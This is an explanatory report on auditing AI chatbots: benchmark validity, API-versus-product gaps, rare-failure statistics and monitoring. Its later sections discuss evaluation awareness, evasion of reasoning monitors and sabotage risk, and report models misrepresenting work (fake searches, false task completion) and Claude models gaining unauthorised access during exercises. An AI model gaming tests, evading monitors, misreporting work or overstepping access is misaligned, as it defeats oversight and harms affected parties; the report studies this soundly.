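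Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has also begun to grade individual benchmarks. In October 2026, it announced that it had rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that four more came with too little information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). An auditor who uses a published benchmark can't assume that someone has checked it.

### Average scores and consistency

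A benchmark can test the right ability and still mislead readers about how dependable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants.

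The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Much of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The drop was far larger for weaker models. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

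Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had got them wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which makes the figures less relevant to a text-only product. Still, the distinction between average performance and consistency matters for audits, because many safety claims are about consistency. A company that says its chatbot never describes methods of self-harm is making a claim about every reply, and that claim is false if only 97 percent of replies comply.

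### Benchmark rank and real work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark results with performance on its own staff's work. In the first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

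In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A benchmark that supplies the experiment and asks only for the analysis would not have exposed this mistake. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and work: designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often calibrate difficulty against earlier AI systems rather than people, and companies sometimes train models for the test.

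Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on that exam's easy questions, yet it was one of the six that fell short on Epoch's tasks.

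A model's rank also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation, which judged acceptability by its own standards, so the results may not hold for legal work or customer service. The results are good evidence that a top benchmark rank does not guarantee acceptable work, but weak evidence of how large the shortfall is in other fields.

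### The layers between the model and the user

The second inference, from the tested model to the product, is unsafe because commercial chatbots do much more than pass each message to the model and display the answer. The model's score may therefore not reflect how the hypothetical chatbot for teenagers would respond to a 15-year-old's message.

1. The product identifies the account and selects a model. The choice may depend on the subscription, or on an experiment in which the company gives different users different versions.
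2. The product adds text that the teenager does not see. This includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. It may also include memories from past conversations and documents or web pages that the product has retrieved.
3. The model generates a reply, using settings that the company has chosen for how much its wording varies and how long it reasons first. It may call on tools such as web search.
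4. Filters may block or change the reply before the product formats it and puts it on the screen.

A tester who uses the API with default settings sends the message almost directly to the third step, with no hidden instructions, memories or tools.

The system prompt alone can change how a product behaves. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and classified each as protecting users or working against them. Nearly every product had at least one protective instruction, but only 23.9 percent had protections in all eight areas studied, which include privacy, truthfulness and manipulation. About 40 percent had at least one instruction that worked against users. One prompt included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another instructed the model to refuse to discuss emotional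 topics and to offer no guidance or support if the user persisted. Under that instruction, a model that had passed a self-harm test through the API could refuse to help a teenager in crisis.

Classifying instructions takes judgement, and a model may not follow every instruction. Lin and colleagues' results show what developers told their products to do, but an auditor would have to test the products to find out how they behave.

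### The same questions through the API and the chat window

Wang and colleagues at Stanford University measured the combined effect of these layers in a study published in September 2026. They sent identical prompts to the APIs and the web interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, covering seven systems in all. Six of their nine benchmarks tested general abilities such as mathematics, science and common sense. The other three tested social bias, expert factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

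The researchers tried to remove every difference except the route by which a prompt reached the model. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and other personalisation, and started a fresh chat for each question. They switched off tools for ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini's web search could not be switched off, so they asked Gemini in every prompt not to use it. Software held each question until all the sessions were ready and then submitted it to all of them within seconds, so that a model update could not affect only one route. The researchers ran every question five times by each route, reduced all replies to plain text and scored them with the same program. A manual check of 1,280 answers agreed with the program 98.7 percent of the time.

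Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9 percent through the API and 94.8 percent through the chat interface. All seven systems did worse on both measures through the chat interface.

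| System | Accuracy gap (API minus interface, points) | Test-retest agreement, API / interface | Sycophantic verdicts, API / interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% / 91.2% | 32.4% / 29.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% / 90.9% | 15.2% / 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% / 95.7% | 27.4% / 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% / 96.9% | 23.0% / 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% / 97.8% | 20.8% / 31.9% |
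| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% / 96.1% | 14.2% / 33.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% / 95.2% | 13.4% / 21.2% |

The last column comes from a sycophancy test, which of the nine benchmarks comes closest to how a chatbot might affect someone's relationships. It is based on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of the 100 items pairs a post whose author the forum cleared with a rewritten version in which the author is at fault. A system is sycophantic on a pair if it clears the author both times. On average, systems did this on about 21 percent of pairs through the API and 33 percent through the chat interface. This was by far the largest gap on any of the nine benchmarks, so API results were the poorest guide to the product here. On science questions, the average gap was only 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic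 twice as often in the chat interface as through the API. Only GPT 5.3 Instant did better in the chat interface, by a margin small enough to be chance.

The difference varied by system and benchmark, so an auditor could not correct for it by subtracting 3.4 points from every API score. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and the interface did better in two of those. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower through the interface on WinoGrande, a test of common sense about what a sentence refers to, but less than one point lower on another common-sense test.

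Rankings also differed between the API and the interface. On the bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower through the interface (90.8 to 93.9 percent). The correlation between API and interface rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. It was lowest where the systems had similar scores, as on the general-knowledge test MMLU (0.11). It was 0.96 on the test of expert knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent. A large lead on the API is therefore much more likely to hold in the product than a small one.

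Wang and colleagues also compare the gap between API and interface scores with the effect of changing models. Through the API, scores for GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring direction. The average gap between API and interface for GPT 5.4 Thinking was 5.0 points, though this depends heavily on WinoGrande, and the average for the other eight benchmarks is only 3.3 points. Even so, switching between the API and the interface can change scores almost as much as switching to a new version, which a company would be unlikely to release without testing it again.

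### Can API settings reproduce the product?

If testers could make the API behave like the chat product by changing its settings, they could keep the cheaper method. The researchers first tried this on five systems by adding approximate copies of the companies' system prompts, which had circulated publicly. Test-retest agreement fell to 95.4 percent, close to the interface's level, but the average absolute accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

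Adding the prompt moved individual models' results in different directions. It raised Gemini 3 Flash Fast's rate of sycophantic verdicts from 14 to 44 percent, above the 33 percent in the interface. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 21 to 12 percent, further from the interface's 32 percent. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so this experiment does not show how much the real prompts contribute.

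The team then varied the settings that control randomness in the wording, using four models and two benchmarks. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight tests. Varying the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one test out of eight, where the range was only 2.2 points.

The main limit of the study is that outsiders cannot confirm which model is behind a chat interface. Wang and colleagues matched each product to the closest model in the companies' documentation, but a company could use a different version in its chat product. Part of the gap may therefore come from the model rather than the layers around it. The API score is a misleading guide to the product either way, but the company's engineers need to know the cause to fix the problem. An auditor with access to internal records could identify the model, which is one reason to want the AAL-2 check that the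 tested model is the one the public uses.

The study also covers only one subscription level per company, and its prompts are exam questions rather than natural conversations. Ordinary users often have memory and web search switched on, so the gap between their experience and the API results may be larger or smaller than the study found.

### Which audit claims can a score support?

There is a strong case for using benchmarks to compare models under fixed conditions. Wang and colleagues tested GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant with the same questions, scoring and API route. The newer model scored 9 points lower on WinoGrande and 6.6 points lower on HellaSwag, both tests of common sense, but its rate of sycophantic verdicts improved from 32 to 18 percent. An auditor could use such results to show that an update had made a model worse at something, even if the benchmark was an imperfect measure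 of common sense. The API's greater consistency helps because a real change is easier to detect when repeated runs agree.

Another reason for not testing the chat product directly is the time it takes. To avoid overloading the chat services, Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, asking all 28,659 questions in the six original general benchmarks once would take almost 24 days, so the team used 858 of them instead. The companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use of the chat window, so an outside auditor may need permission to test the product at all.

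A score can directly support a claim that names the test, model version, access route, settings and date. For example, an auditor could report that a given model answered 94 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly on May 1 when queried through the API at default settings. With repeated runs and estimates of sampling error, the auditor could add that the model did better or worse than its predecessor on the same test.

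To claim that the model is good at reasoning, the auditor would also need evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning, such as agreement with other tests and success on realistic tasks. To claim that the model is reliable, the auditor would have to report how often it succeeds on every repeated attempt at a task. Neither claim would cover how the model behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

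To support a claim about the product, an auditor has to test the product itself, which could mean running a smaller set of questions through the chat window, with the same accounts and settings that customers have, to check whether the API result holds. This matters most when a score is close to the pass mark. If the maker of the teenagers' chatbot had to keep sycophantic verdicts below 30 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pass when tested through the API, with 27.4 percent, and fail when tested in the chat window, with 55.8 percent. Even the chat window test measures only verdicts on forum posts, not changes in how teenagers treat their friends or parents.

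## What can testing a sample of outputs show about rare failures?

In an output audit, auditors judge a sample of a system's replies. They write prompts or generate them with a model, send them to the system, and have people or another model label each reply as acceptable or not. The test with 500 self-harm messages was a small output audit. A test of that size can easily detect a failure that occurs in one reply in 100. A company with hundreds of millions of users also needs to know about failures that occur once in 100,000 replies, and a sample of ordinary size will usually miss them.

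In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divide an audit into steps and give the auditor AI help with several of them. Their auditors tested a shopping chatbot. The auditor chooses a type of shopper, a product and a kind of failure to look for, such as unsafe advice. One AI agent suggests prompts, for instance asking which supplements could replace a parent's blood sugar medication. The auditor picks or rewrites a prompt, reads the reply and decides whether to press further. When the conversation ends, a second agent flags possible failures for the auditor to confirm or dismiss, and a third drafts the report.

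### Finding failures and comparing groups

Output audits are good at showing that a system can fail. A single reproducible failure disproves a claim that the system never fails in that way, even if the prompt was contrived. AI agents can help auditors find such failures. When 71 auditors worked both with and without agents, the agents raised the average share of successful attacks from 4.0 to 14.2 percent and led individual auditors to try a wider range of attacks.

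Output audits can also compare how a system treats different groups. The auditor sends pairs of prompts that are identical except for one detail about the user, such as sex or race. If the system's recommendations differ consistently, that detail caused the difference. The auditor can establish this without knowing how often real customers send such prompts.

Comparing failure rates takes many prompts when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if one model fails 1 percent of the time and another 0.5 percent, auditors need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same calculation applies to comparing two groups of users if the auditor tests each group with its own set of prompts.

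### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of conversations, and auditors test *n* conversations drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that they find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than one time in 20.

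Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on it when a suspected side effect did not appear in any trial, because the drug may still cause it.

By this rule, 3,000 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1 percent. Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of APIs and chat windows, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. If 900 million people each have one conversation a week, up to 900,000 of those conversations could fail without contradicting the audit. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot establish that.

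| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 900 million conversations | The same, if the labeller catches 70% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.2 million | 7.4 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900,000 | 1.3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 27,000 | 39,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 900 | 1,300 |

To lower the bound to one in a million, auditors need about three million tests with no failures. At the chat-window study's pace of 150 queries every three hours, 3,000 tests would take two and a half days and three million would take almost seven years. A person reading one reply a minute would need 50,000 hours to label all three million replies.

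Clean results are much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 1 percent. But if the true rate is 0.1 percent, a set of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests) will produce no failures 59 percent of the time.

Auditors who find failures also need an upper bound on the failure rate. In the invented self-harm test, 6 of 500 replies (1.2 percent) were unsafe, which is below the 2 percent criterion. If the 500 messages were a random sample of what teenagers write to the chatbot, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.4 percent. The chatbot passes if the criterion applies only to the 500 replies, but the auditor cannot be 95 percent confident that its overall failure rate is below 2 percent.

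Companies often publish too little for readers to do these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0 percent may be rounded, and that developers count different things. In one result it examined, OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task. In another, Anthropic counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Readers can't simply use either number as *n* in the formula.

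### Errors by labellers

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the labeller recognises every failure. If the labeller catches 70 percent of failures, a clean result limits the rate of *noticed* failures to 3/*n*, so the bound on all failures is 3/(0.7 × *n*). For 3,000 tests, the bound on all failures rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.14 percent.

Auditors also have to measure the 70 percent detection rate. They could give the labeller 100 replies that experts have identified as failures. If it catches 70 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 60 percent, which would raise the bound to about 0.17 percent. This correction works only if the labeller misses failures more or less at random. If it never flags replies that encourage a teenager to keep secrets, no number of clean tests can put a bound on how often that failure occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly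 recommends that when a medical trial reports no side effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

A labeller that wrongly flags 1 percent of good replies will produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 tests. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, those tests will include only about three real failures, so someone has to review every flag before the auditor can report a rate.

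Human review helps less if the reviewers defer to the AI. Park and colleagues found that auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. An auditor who confirms whatever the agent flags will not catch what the agent missed. The agents and the shopping chatbot also ran on models from the same Gemini 2.5 family. This may matter because automated testers can share the blind spots of the models they test, as Park and colleagues note.

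The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted a list of failures, but also wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They thought the auditing agents needed evaluation too. The researchers' dashboard keeps both verdicts when the auditor and the AI disagree, so a later reviewer can at least find the contested cases.

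Labellers may also disagree because they apply different standards. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, who counts borderline replies as harmful, will report a higher failure rate for the same model. A failure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the labeller applied.

### Adversarial and correlated prompts

The bound also holds only if the prompts represent ordinary use. Many audits use adversarial prompts, which testers design to provoke failures, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the product fails for its users. Suppose a chatbot handles blunt requests for self-harm methods perfectly but fails whenever a teenager hints at the subject. If the test set contains only blunt requests, the chatbot will pass every test, even if most real conversations on the subject consist of hints.

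Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the test sets resemble what attackers write.

A high failure rate on adversarial prompts is equally hard to translate into a failure rate for users. In Park and colleagues' study, the success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent because the auditors had help, while the chatbot stayed the same. Neither figure is an estimate of how often shoppers receive harmful advice.

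Adversarial tests can still provide strong evidence about what a model is capable of. Suppose a team's attack campaigns succeed 90 percent of the time against models known to be unsafe and 10 percent of the time against safe ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. To make this argument, the team has to try its methods on a reference model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the results of such trials. If a tester sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous reply, they count as one campaign rather than 100 independent tests.

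Similar prompts weaken the bound for the same reason. If auditors write 300 prompts and paraphrase them to make 3,000, a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Statisticians estimate the lost information with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 3,000 tests then provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.19 percent. With 25 prompts per family and the same correlation, the bound is about 0.34 percent. Kaur recommends this formula only as an approximation and prefers statistical models that represent the correlation directly.

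Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model shows how counting failures by prompt instead of by reply can obscure a result. The company sent the model 328 prompts five times each and reported that four prompts had produced at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates that the share of such prompts is between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But users receive individual replies, and readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 replies was harmful.

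### Forecasting failures that the sample does not contain

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. *The Instability of Safety (2025)* tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that a single reply matched the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt only 92.5 percent of the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions, but at least one of its 10,000 replies was harmful for 74 percent. An automated judge labelled the replies, and one false alarm among a question's 10,000 replies is enough to add that question to the 74 percent. But the same judge found harmful replies to only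 17.9 percent of the questions for Olmo 3 7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

To avoid collecting so many replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create a version that misbehaves more often, then sample replies from that version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the altered one. About 50 of 500 replies from the altered version will be harmful, and each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

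However, each estimate applies to only one prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) warns that estimators of this general kind can be biased or collapse to zero for the rarest events, which is where auditors most need them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered version by sampling from the original model and shifting effort towards partly written replies that seem likely to end in a failure. This method still uses the model's internal signals, so an auditor with access only to the chat window could not apply it.

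*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small sample of prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. For each sampled prompt, the researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimated the probability *p* of a dangerous reply and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest score in the larger set.

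When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the forecast is one in 10,000, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and sometimes outside that range. This is accurate enough to warn a company that a failure will probably appear after release, but too rough to check a criterion such as "under 0.1 percent". Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, which was true in their misuse experiments because a model had written both sets from the same instructions.

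OpenAI researchers have tried to make test prompts resemble real use by taking them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted failures in 20 categories, and after release the team ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

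Among categories whose failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether failures would become more or less common 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which had caused failures in the past, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation's predictions were right 92 percent of the time, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, close to chance. This is direct evidence that results on such prompts are a poor guide to how failure rates change in ordinary use.

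The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. They also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Because the method regenerates only one reply, it also misses harm that builds up over many turns.

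Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) therefore repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely connected with agentic work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, because few WildChat conversations involve such work. An auditor could use this method to roughly rank common chat failures. Validation by someone outside OpenAI would also be useful, since the company's staff designed both studies and only they could see the real rates.

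### When the product and its users keep changing

Every bound and forecast so far describes a fixed mix of prompts and a fixed system. But a company can change its chatbot's hidden instructions overnight, and people's use of it changes with the school year, the news and the features on offer. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's failure rate varied more during the life of a single model than between that model and the next. Updates to the hidden instructions may explain part of this variation. An auditor who sampled conversations in one week could not assume that the rate would hold the next week. Some failures may not appear in any test before release, so *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) looks for them in real conversations, using signs in how people respond.

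Personalisation can make a system behave differently for different users, even on the same day. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and sent back the replies. The researchers sent the same prompts to the corresponding models through the API, where each request starts without any memory of the user. In response to a request for company recommendations, 93 percent of the API replies included Tesla and 91 percent included Patagonia, compared with 35 and 37 percent of the replies from users' accounts. The replies from users' accounts were more varied for all nine recommendation prompts.

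Answers to factual questions also varied. On one multiple-choice medical question, users' accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that never came up through the API. In a further test, the researchers simulated users by adding old conversations before each of 514 exam questions. For 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary API runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 25 percent.

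These results do not isolate the effect of personalisation, because chat products differ from the API in other ways too. Four of the 13 prompts that users pasted in were benchmark questions, which the researchers chose because the models' answers to them already varied. The replies users received to those four therefore overstate the variation on a typical question. Simulated users are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. When the researchers gave the models short descriptions of invented users, the recommendations sometimes varied even more than they did for real people.

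The main danger with rare failures is that they may be concentrated among a few users. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5 percent of conversations with the 1 percent of teenagers whose saved history mentions an earlier crisis, and never fails with anyone else. The overall rate is 0.05 percent. A representative sample of 3,000 conversations would miss the problem about 22 percent of the time, and a test that used only new accounts would always miss it. Auditors who suspect such a pattern would do better to sample the at-risk group separately and report a bound on its failure rate.

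### Auditing as continuous monitoring

Because the system and its use both change, Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors continuously monitor the deployed system for constraint violations. The auditor turns a desired property into a constraint, for example that no more than 0.1 percent of replies may be unsafe. The auditor keeps sampling from the system, estimates the risk that it is violating the constraint, and triggers an intervention when that risk becomes too high. The company uses the findings to correct the model, and the audit succeeds if the corrected model meets the constraint.

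Suppose an auditor labels 3,000 random conversations a week and the usual failure rate is 0.05 percent. The auditor will find one or two failures in an average week. If an update raises the rate to 0.5 percent, there will be about 15, and the auditor will notice within days. A rise to 0.1 percent would produce about three failures, which could easily be chance, so the auditor would need many more weeks of data. Monitoring can therefore catch sudden deteriorations much sooner than an annual audit, but rare failures still require large samples.

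Repeated checks also create more opportunities for error. A monitor with a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm each week has a 93 percent chance of raising at least one in a year. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for sequential decisions, some of which remain valid however often the auditor looks at the data. They also note that the correct labels may arrive late or never, and that using an AI model as the auditor raises the question of who audits that model. They propose a research agenda and do not test a monitoring system on a chatbot.

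The proposal depends on constraints that people can state and measure, and Vadlamani and colleagues find that safety has few of them. Fairness audits can use rules such as the 0.8 threshold that US employment regulators apply to selection rates, but much safety research relies on the idea that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. They suggest writing separate specifications for particular fields, as environmental and financial law do. For the teenagers' chatbot, specialists would have to agree on what counts as an unsafe reply to a message about self-harm, which users to sample separately, and what failure rate should lead the company to withdraw an update.

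## Can an audit establish how a model behaves when it is not being tested?

A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations, including ones that no test has covered. "The chatbot gave safe replies to 494 of 500 messages about self-harm" is a claim about outputs, and anyone with the transcripts can check it. "The chatbot does not encourage teenagers to hide self-harm from their parents" is a claim about a disposition, because it also covers future conversations, kinds of teenagers the auditors did not anticipate, and features the company has not yet released.

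Engineers routinely certify that a steel beam will hold ten tonnes without testing that particular beam, because they understand why steel bends and have tested others of the same kind. Auditors of AI models have much less theory to rely on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face breach described below, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

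A language model can detect signs of a test in the text it is given, and may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A larger sample of test conversations does not solve this problem, because the added conversations are also tests.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It weakens an audit only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. If auditors run 3,000 tests and find no failures, only 600 of those tests are evidence about ordinary use. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. If the model recognises every test, the 3,000 tests put no bound on its failure rate in ordinary use. In practice, auditors do not know the recognition rate, so they cannot simply make this correction.

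One way to measure whether a model can recognize tests is to show it transcripts and ask which come from tests. Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

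A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Auditors therefore also search a model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks that a situation looks artificial. Counting these remarks gives a minimum for how often the model suspects a test, because its written reasoning may omit things that affect its behaviour. Researchers with access to the model's internals can check whether this recognition affects behaviour by suppressing the activity associated with it and seeing whether the model behaves worse.

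OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety document released with the model in November 2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in the new model, according to the excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That makes the signs of awareness harder to interpret, since auditors often look for them in that same reasoning.

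Outside evaluators have raised this problem for at least a year. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR thought the conclusions about the models' inclinations might be overconfident, partly because of evaluation awareness. In March, METR (2026) raised the same concern about the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

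Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use. OpenAI simulated deployment by having a new model continue real conversations, which should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented prompts do. This method works best for ordinary chat. Auditors have few real examples of models with a chance to copy themselves or disable a safeguard, and it would be reckless to give a model a real chance just to observe what it does.

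### When a test reaches the real world

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises from the same outside supplier. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is normal in such exercises, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released versions.

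Anthropic first found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. A request from METR, an outside evaluator, helped uncover it, because staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling the material. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic had not known which of its own tests were connected to the internet, so an auditor should check a test's isolation independently.

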